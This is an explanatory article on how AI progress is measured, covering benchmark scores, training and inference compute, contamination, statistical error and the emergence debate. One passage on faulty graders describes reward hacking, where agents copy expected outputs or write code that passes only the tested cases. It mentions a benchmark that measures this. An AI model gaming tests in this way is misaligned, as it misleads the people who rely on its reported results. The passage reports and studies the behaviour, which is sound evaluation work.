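# Measuring AI Progress: Benchmark Trends, Training and Inference Compute, and Real-World Impact

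## What benchmarks, compute and progress mean

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by giving successive models the same tests and plotting the scores against either each model's release date or the amount of computation that went into it. These tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own, and now also write software and operate computers. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable when it is released.

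Progress here means growth in capability, or what models are able to do. Researchers can't measure capability directly, so they infer it from performance on particular tasks under particular conditions. Most of the difficulty lies in drawing conclusions about ability from test results, and then conclusions about the world from ability.

### From one question to a curve

GPQA Diamond is a good first benchmark to consider because it is small and has already gone through a benchmark's full life cycle. It is part of a set of multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, includes a worked example. In a certain population, 1 person in 400 has a cancer caused by a completely recessive allele, b. What proportion of people carry b but should not expect to get the cancer?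 The choices are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400.

A recessive disease needs two copies of the allele. If q is the allele's frequency and people pair at random, the share of people with two copies is q² = 1/400, so q = 0.05. The other allele has a frequency of 0.95, so people with one copy of each make up 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 of the population, or 38/400. Other examples involve titration chemistry or the energy levels of a quantum oscillator.

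The tester instructs the model to reason step by step and end with a sentence in a fixed format that gives the letter of its answer. A short program looks for that sentence and compares the letter with the answer key. The model earns a point only if the letters match, and the program doesn't grade its reasoning. The score is the percentage of the 198 questions the model gets right, so each question is worth about half a percentage point.

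Blind guessing would score 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that on the full set of 448 questions, skilled people from other fields scored 34% with more than half an hour of web searching per question, and specialists scored 65%. The Diamond subset keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

Repeat the exercise for each new model and the percentages become a curve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, because answers vary from run to run, and averages the results. These are some of Epoch AI's scores:

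| Model | Developer | Version released | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | June 2023 | 31% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 49% |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 69% |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 85% |

A chart of the frontier usually connects only the record scores, so GPT-4.5 would fall below the line. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the human expert score on the Diamond questions as 81.2%, which models first passed in late 2024. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.4% in Epoch AI's test in October 2026, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects scores.

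By then the test had little left to measure. On Vals AI's September 2026 list, the top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a spread of one and a half questions out of 198, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. This is saturation, the point at which top models score too high for a benchmark to distinguish them. Researchers then write a harder test. On one successor, Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. But 38% on the new test can't be compared with 85% on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves a series of short curves instead of one long trend line. Two later measures are meant to connect these curves, the Epoch Capabilities Index (one score fitted from many benchmarks) and the time horizon (the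 length of task a model can complete, measured by how long it takes a human expert).

### Where the compute goes

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with incoming text. The text comes as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train the model in two main stages, and then people use it. Training and use both require compute.

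In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For a single token, the loss is 1.39 if p is 0.25, 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 0 if p is 1. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to resolve open problems in mathematics. He measured them on OpenAI's internal code, so they can't be compared directly with other companies' figures.

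The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed.) Passing one token through a model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a pass in the other direction, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the cost of that backward pass at twice the forward one. Two and four make six, hence the rule of thumb that *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) calls the backbone of modern scaling-law papers, the literature that fits formulas relating performance to compute:

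training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Compute FLOPs* estimates that a single Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, would need about 11,600 days for this training at its theoretical top speed. Real training runs typically reach 30–70% of that speed. The rule fits models that use every parameter on every token, and it underestimates compute for very long inputs.

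Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model tries tasks, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of checks, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that score well. RL uses compute both to generate the attempts, many of which fail, and to update the model's parameters. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest. Pachocki describes it as drawing out abilities already latent after pretraining. A reasoning model is one that RL has taught to write out long working before it answers.

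Inference is the use of the finished model. It needs no backward pass, so it takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. A model of GPT-3's size uses about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate a thousand-token answer, roughly a billionth of its training compute. Total inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training, which for GPT-3 means 900 billion. Using more compute during inference can also improve answers. When Vals AI tested Claude Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond, the model scored 79.55% with about 2,000 tokens per question and 85.86% when it could reason at length and used about 10,500.

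OpenAI's models show how much the steps after pretraining can matter. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, puts the pretraining loss of both GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 49% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scores 76%. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 69%, so ranking the models by loss alone would have put it above o1. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models, and that pretraining has been improving again since.

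### Reading the curves

Training compute grows too fast to show clearly on a linear scale. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If a linear chart showed GPT-3 one millimetre above the axis, a model of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 32 centimetres up, and models before GPT-3 would be too close to the axis to see. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ takes as much room as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

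The slope of that line is easiest to grasp as a doubling time. A quantity that grows g-fold a year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the models in its data grew about 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.7 to 4.6, so it doubled in a little under six months. Developers achieved this growth by using faster chips (1.4-fold a year), more chips (1.7-fold) and longer training runs (1.5-fold).

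Scores cannot keep rising like this, because they stop at 100%. They tend to follow an S-shaped logistic curve instead. The basic curve is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is how far the model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the test. With four options per question, guessing sets a floor of 25%, and the formula becomes 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If ability rises in equal steps, with x going from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the scores are 26%, 34%, 63%, 91% and 99%. The same improvement in ability adds about 8 points at either end of the curve and about 29 in the middle.

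Scores on MMLU, an older benchmark of general knowledge with questions from history to genetics, have followed a full S-curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the true ceiling is near 93%, and any improving model's scores would slow as they approached it, as they did after GPT-4. Early results cannot show where an S-curve will bend, because far below its midpoint a logistic curve grows by a nearly constant factor at each step, as an exponential does.

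### From compute to impact

Compute and methods (training techniques and data) produce a model's capabilities. Benchmark scores come from testing those capabilities. Impact, such as faster work, discoveries, revenue or harm, comes from people using them. A rising score therefore predicts impact only to the extent that the test requires the abilities the work needs, and only if people use the model.

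The links from compute to ability, from ability to benchmark scores, and from scores to real-world use can each fail separately. Extra pretraining can improve a model less than a change of method, as GPT-4.5 and o1 showed. A model can score below its ability. Yi-34B, a Chinese model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, worse than blind guessing, and Epoch AI traced this to answers in the wrong format, which earn no points. A model can also score above its ability if the questions leaked into its training text. Even a valid score may not mean the model is useful outside the test. By 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark but, as Second Thoughts recalls, were still useless for most tasks. Lee attributes this partly to benchmarks favouring work that is self-contained and easy to check. In a real workplace, jobs depend on other people, goals shift halfway through,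 and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

Forecasters, laboratories and governments nonetheless rely on these measurements. In April 2026 Lee extrapolated a doubling time of six or seven months and estimated that AI would complete month-long programming tasks in 2028. Laboratories use capability measurements to decide when to add safeguards or hold back. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, and base decisions on development and release on test results. Pachocki would go further and have companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them crosses until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Governments set legal thresholds in FLOP. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training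 took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains, EU law presumes a systemic risk, and the developer has two weeks to notify the authorities. Compute thresholds can miss advanced models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that the company now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵.

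Whether such decisions are well founded depends on three questions. Do trends in benchmark scores predict effects on work, science and the economy? How do gains in capability depend on the compute that developers and users use at each stage, and how much do better methods add? When does a jump or bend in a curve reflect a breakthrough in the models, rather than an effect of the test or the chart's scale?

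## How a benchmark score is made and what distorts it

A benchmark score depends on the model and on choices made by the people who write the test, run it and report the result. A choice that adds about the same number of points to every model's score raises the trend line without changing its slope. If a choice favours newer models, the slope gets steeper, which looks like faster progress on a chart.

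### From a bug report to a percentage

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair software. Each task comes from a resolved bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the test works. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were vague or unfair, so three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and tries to fix the bug. A grading program then runs tests that the model can't see, which check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

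Two testers can get different scores for the same model, partly because they may use different tasks. For its *SWE-bench Verified* results page, Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own infrastructure. The model also needs a scaffold, the software that lets it open files and run commands. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a difference between January and March scores may partly reflect the upgrade. The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, one attempt earns 0.3 points on average, but allowing five attempts and counting any success raises the average to 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. Longer reasoning can also raise scores, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond.

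Small technical settings can matter as much. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. By default, their testing software cut off every answer at 256 tokens, stopping some models mid-calculation, so they raised the limit to 1,000. The software also took the last number in each response as the answer, and marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. When people extracted those answers by hand for a subset of models, the findings barely changed.

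Settings like these mostly affect the level of a trend, provided the tester keeps them fixed and publishes them. But even a fixed setting can change the slope. For example, a tight token limit lowers a reasoning model's score much more than that of a model that answers briefly.

### How much of a lead is luck

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its writers could have asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error of a model's score is the typical distance between that score and the share of the whole pool the model would get right. If the model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard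 errors each way, from about 74% to 86%.

The error in a comparison is larger, because both scores are uncertain. For two models near 80%, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or 4.0 points, so a lead of less than about 8 points could easily be luck. A single run of each model therefore can't establish that GPT-5, at 85%, is better on the benchmark than o3, at 82%.

A tester can compare two models more precisely when both answer the same questions. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, model A gets 163 right and model B gets 153, a lead of 5 points. If they agree on 180 questions, the lead comes entirely from the other 20, of which A gets 15 right and B gets 5. Miller's formula for paired scores uses the difference on each question and gives a standard error of 2.2 points instead of about 4. The lead is now more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Pairing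 helps whenever models tend to get the same questions wrong, as they usually do.

Repeating the test also helps, but it only reduces the random variation in a model's answers, not the error that comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and plausible assumptions about their difficulty, asking each question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He estimates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 points. Many benchmarks have fewer independent questions than their size suggests. MGSM, for example, poses the same 250 maths problems in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this overlap, its standard error was 1.62 points, almost twice the 0.86 that comes from treating all 2,500 items as independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't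 Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error formulas are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, such as GPQA Diamond.

Across many models, sampling error scatters scores around the trend without changing its slope. Questions that happen to be hard lower every model's score, so they mainly shift the whole trend down. But a line through record scores runs slightly too high because it selects for lucky results, and a slope drawn through two or three neighbouring models may be mostly noise.

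### Questions the model has seen before

Benchmark questions and answers circulate on the internet, and some end up in the training data. This is called contamination, and it can let a model reproduce a memorized answer it could not have worked out.

To measure the effect on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues had people write a new test, GSM1k, with 1,205 problems that no model could have seen. The new problems matched GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than the old. A model that did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K had therefore probably benefited from exposure to GSM8K.

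The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new test, and nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it. Models with larger gaps also tended to assign higher probability to the text of the GSM8K questions, which suggests partial memorisation. But Phi-2 still solved over half of the new problems, despite scoring 6 points lower. The frontier models of the time scored almost the same on both tests, probably because they could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Contamination on GSM8K thus inflated the scores of some weaker models but hardly affected the frontier trend.

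Later evidence from a harder benchmark is less reassuring. In 2026 OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about SWE-bench Verified tasks, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's ID. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, and concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It did not estimate how many points exposure adds. But public test items spread further every year, and newer models have had more chances to learn them, so contamination tends to inflate the rate of improvement as well as the scores themselves.

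Developers try to filter test items out of their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Checking for similar meaning is necessary because a filter that looks for matching text can miss a paraphrase, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. Fresh or private questions are a stronger defence. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found rarer and milder contamination. SWE-bench Pro also has public tasks, so the switch may only postpone the problem.

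### Training for the test

Training on questions similar to a benchmark's can also raise a model's score, even if the test questions themselves were not in its training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 openly available models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

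The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

Two further experiments support this reading. When the researchers gave the extra training only to older models, those models scored 9 and 22 points higher than the same models without it, close to the original gaps. The researchers also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. In the standard version, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no clear lead. When the same questions listed four lettered options,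 as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers would have helped in both versions, so the newer models had mainly become better at multiple choice.

Most of the apparent gain per unit of compute had come from preparation for the test. The researchers plotted the best score at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all of them, and measured the area between the two curves. Giving all the models equal practice shrank that area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

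A model that handles exam questions better is arguably a better model, at least for users with questions of that kind, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely accept this. They compare practising for a test to runners' training at altitude before the Mexico City Olympics, and they don't call it cheating. Their result means that a steeper curve on a popular test can reflect a change in what developers train their models to practise. It doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole was a sixth of what it seemed, because they held compute fixed while developers were rapidly adding more, and because their largest model had 70 billion parameters and none was at the frontier. Testers can correct for differences in practice by giving every model the same practice, but only if they can train the models, which excludes most frontier systems. Where they can't, they can use unfamiliar formats.

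### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

Errors in the answer key push scores down. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using its own AI agent and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, then ran its own checks and put the error rate at 18%.

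The makers of Humanity's Last Exam wanted questions that frontier models got wrong, and selecting for these raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that a model answers 80% of the sound questions correctly but never matches a wrong key. Discarding every question where the model's answer matches the key removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and none of the faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers might have caught the faulty questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check its accuracy fully.

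If a share e of the answer keys is wrong, a model that answers a share a of the questions correctly will score about a × (1 − e). With e at 29%, a perfect model scores 71%, and a real gain of 10 points shows up as about 7. With e at 18%, a perfect model scores 82%, and the same gain shows up as about 8. Wrong keys therefore lower both scores and measured gains, and they make a trend flatten early, as MMLU's did. The obvious remedy is to vet the questions, which is expensive, and FutureHouse has released a smaller vetted set.

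Automated tests can have the same fault. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests call a function by a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests check fixes for three. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84% on the full set of 500, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

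Some models had seen information about the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the bug report did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included that setting from the software's later release notes. Faulty tests lowered the score and contamination raised it, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

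A model may also pass the tests without doing the task. An agent that can run commands might find the expected outputs and copy them, or write a program that works only for the tested cases. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *BAITBENCH* measures it by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. RL can encourage reward hacking because it reinforces whatever scores well. Reward hacking inflates scores, and it also makes the trend steeper if more capable agents find more shortcuts. Testers can counter it by hiding the tests, inspecting how the agent reached its result, or paying people to grade the work, as OpenAI does for its GDPval benchmark of professional tasks. A project's maintainers might still reject a program that passes every test without shortcuts.

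### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model then finds the ratings that best fit all the wins and losses. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead to about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Companies could test many versions and publish only the best result. This inflates ratings even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating includes random error. In the researchers' own Arena tests, the standard error was about 10 points. With errors of that size, the best of 27 equally good models would be rated about 20 points too high on average.

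The researchers' simulations gave larger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent, at around 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and 50 from 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated spread between versions was arbitrary. Its own analysis found a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

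LMArena has the better case on luck, because new votes correct a score that was high by chance. But they don't remove the advantage of choosing or building a version that suits Arena voters in particular. LMArena itself said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (statement reproduced by the blogger Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues also found that adding Arena conversations to a model's training data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the result proves nothing about human votes. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

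Selective reporting raises the scores of companies that test many versions, but it affects the trend over time only if the practice becomes more common. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every result permanently. LMArena promised a milder remedy, labeling a score provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if the company has tested more than ten versions in parallel.

### Whether the test measures what its name promises

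Construct validity is the degree to which a score is good evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. It can be low even when the score is accurate, uncontaminated and honestly reported. MMLU, for example, is meant to test knowledge, but the newer models' lead on it almost disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the multiple-choice format.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, and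 the review left out company benchmarks that weren't published at these conferences. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the neglect of statistics is too widespread to be explained by inconsistent reviewing.

Poor validity can distort both the level and the slope of scores, and no correction to the scores will fix it. The AIME, a school maths contest that bans calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's results on it may not carry over to problems with larger numbers, however many AIME questions it answers. Bean and colleagues recommend sampling tasks from the whole range the claim covers, testing side skills such as reading and formatting separately, and comparing results with other tests of the same ability. They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths problems, but recommend more care in using its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

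## Why scores on a single benchmark seem to jump or stall

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so steady progress can look like a sudden jump followed by a stall. This is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 95% has log-odds of about 2.9.

On a logistic curve, equal gains in ability add equal amounts to the log-odds. Suppose each new model arrives six months after the last and gains one unit, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On a benchmark where guessing earns nothing, the scores look like this:

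| Month | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.95 | 5% | |
| 6 | −1.95 | 12% | 7 |
| 12 | −0.95 | 28% | 16 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 51% | 23 |
| 24 | 1.05 | 74% | 23 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 89% | 15 |
| 36 | 3.05 | 95% | 6 |

Ability grows at the same rate throughout, but the score climbs 46 points between months 12 and 24 and only 21 points over the next year. The first gain could easily be mistaken for a breakthrough, and after the second, people start to say that progress has stalled.

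How fast a score rises through the middle of its range also depends on the benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each benchmark a slope, which is steep if its tasks are similarly difficult. On a benchmark with twice the slope, the same models would gain two log-odds units every six months and score 5%, 28%, 74% and 95%, making the climb in half the time.

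Ho and colleagues chose a logistic curve because it is simple and roughly fits how scores behave. A different S-shaped curve would space the same models differently, so log-odds are not a natural unit of ability. A straight line in log-odds is a good reason to doubt that there was a breakthrough, but it doesn't prove that ability grew steadily.

### When every step has to be right

Many benchmarks give a point for a multi-step task only if the whole result is correct. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps, 80% reliability per step gives a success rate of about 1%, 90% gives 12%, and 97% gives 54%. The improvement from 80% to 90% adds 11 percentage points to the score, while the smaller one from 90% to 97% adds 42.

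The steps in a real task are not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a very simple task. The model receives a list that pairs words with numbers, then one word per turn, and has to keep a running total of the matching numbers. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would still have been at 86%. The drop is partly because earlier mistakes lead to later ones. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later on. Larger models still showed this effect, but reasoning models largely did not.

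Other departures from independence raise the success rate. A coding agent, for example, can see an error message and fix its mistake. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If a model has 99% reliability per step on half the tasks and 81% on the other half, its average is still 90%, but it completes about 42% of the 20-step tasks instead of the 12% the formula gives for a uniform 90%. The formula explains why all-or-nothing scores can rise steeply, but it predicts the exact scores poorly.

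### The emergence debate

The best-known argument about sudden jumps concerns scores plotted against model size or training compute, not against time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. The paper gathers published results for five families of models on eight tasks, with a few examples given in the prompt.

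On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Stalled scores could also rise unexpectedly. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later passed without the redesign they had suggested.

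Some of these jumps may only reflect gaps in the data. DeepMind's Gopher family had no model trained with between 1.3 × 10²² and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a 43-fold difference, so even gradual improvement across that range would have looked like a jump.

Wei and colleagues also recognized that the scoring method could cause the jumps. On six tasks where small models scored near chance, their loss on the correct answers was already falling as the models grew. But giving partial credit didn't remove the jumps on the three tasks where Wei and colleagues tried it, and they considered the choice of metric an incomplete explanation at best.

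*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of metric explained most claimed cases of sudden new abilities. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 30% to 60% to 90%. The average number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, from 3.5 to 2 to 0.5, but the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.2% to 8% to 59%, which looks like a sudden new ability.

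The researchers tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump in accuracy disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead. It also disappeared when they kept accuracy but used many more problems, because the small models sometimes succeeded, but too rarely for a small test to detect. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of hand-labelled cases of emergence. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since both metrics are very common in BIG-Bench. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in small image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified a whole set of images correctly.

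They did not claim that real emergence is impossible, and later work has found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes training more than 30 models on the same body of text and comparing their pretraining loss with their scores on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on the other four, including MMLU and the maths test GSM8K, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually.

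That threshold may depend more on familiarity with the test format than on knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that MMLU scores still jumped under a continuous metric, but that practice changed where the jump occurred. Scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP without practice and at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute, after 64,000 practice questions. Scores also rose more smoothly when the test didn't list lettered options. Small models could apparently answer some of the questions but couldn't handle the multiple-choice format.

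Chance also affects when scores jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. Models of the same size differed only in random choices such as their starting parameters, yet at many sizes they fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that couldn't. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The researchers saw the same split on MMLU when they partly reset a small model in 80 random ways and retrained it, and it remained when they used a continuous metric. Developers can't afford to train a frontier model dozens of times, so an apparent threshold may just be the size at which one run happened to succeed.

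Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models of 14 to 410 million parameters during training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. At the same point, several attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, had learned a useful pattern. Copying the patterns of 16 heads into the version from before the jump produced most of the improvement. This is good evidence that a model can acquire a narrow skill abruptly. It is weaker evidence about benchmark scores, because benchmarks average over many skills that a model probably learns at different times.

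The mirage argument works well for arithmetic, less well for MMLU, and not at all for some narrow skills in small models. Even when the underlying measure improves smoothly, a jump can still matter. Someone who needs the total of an invoice has little use for four correct digits out of five. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on what people want, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly ties the question to what counts as mastering a task. An all-or-nothing metric may be better for judging when a model becomes useful, even though a continuous one is better for anticipating the change.

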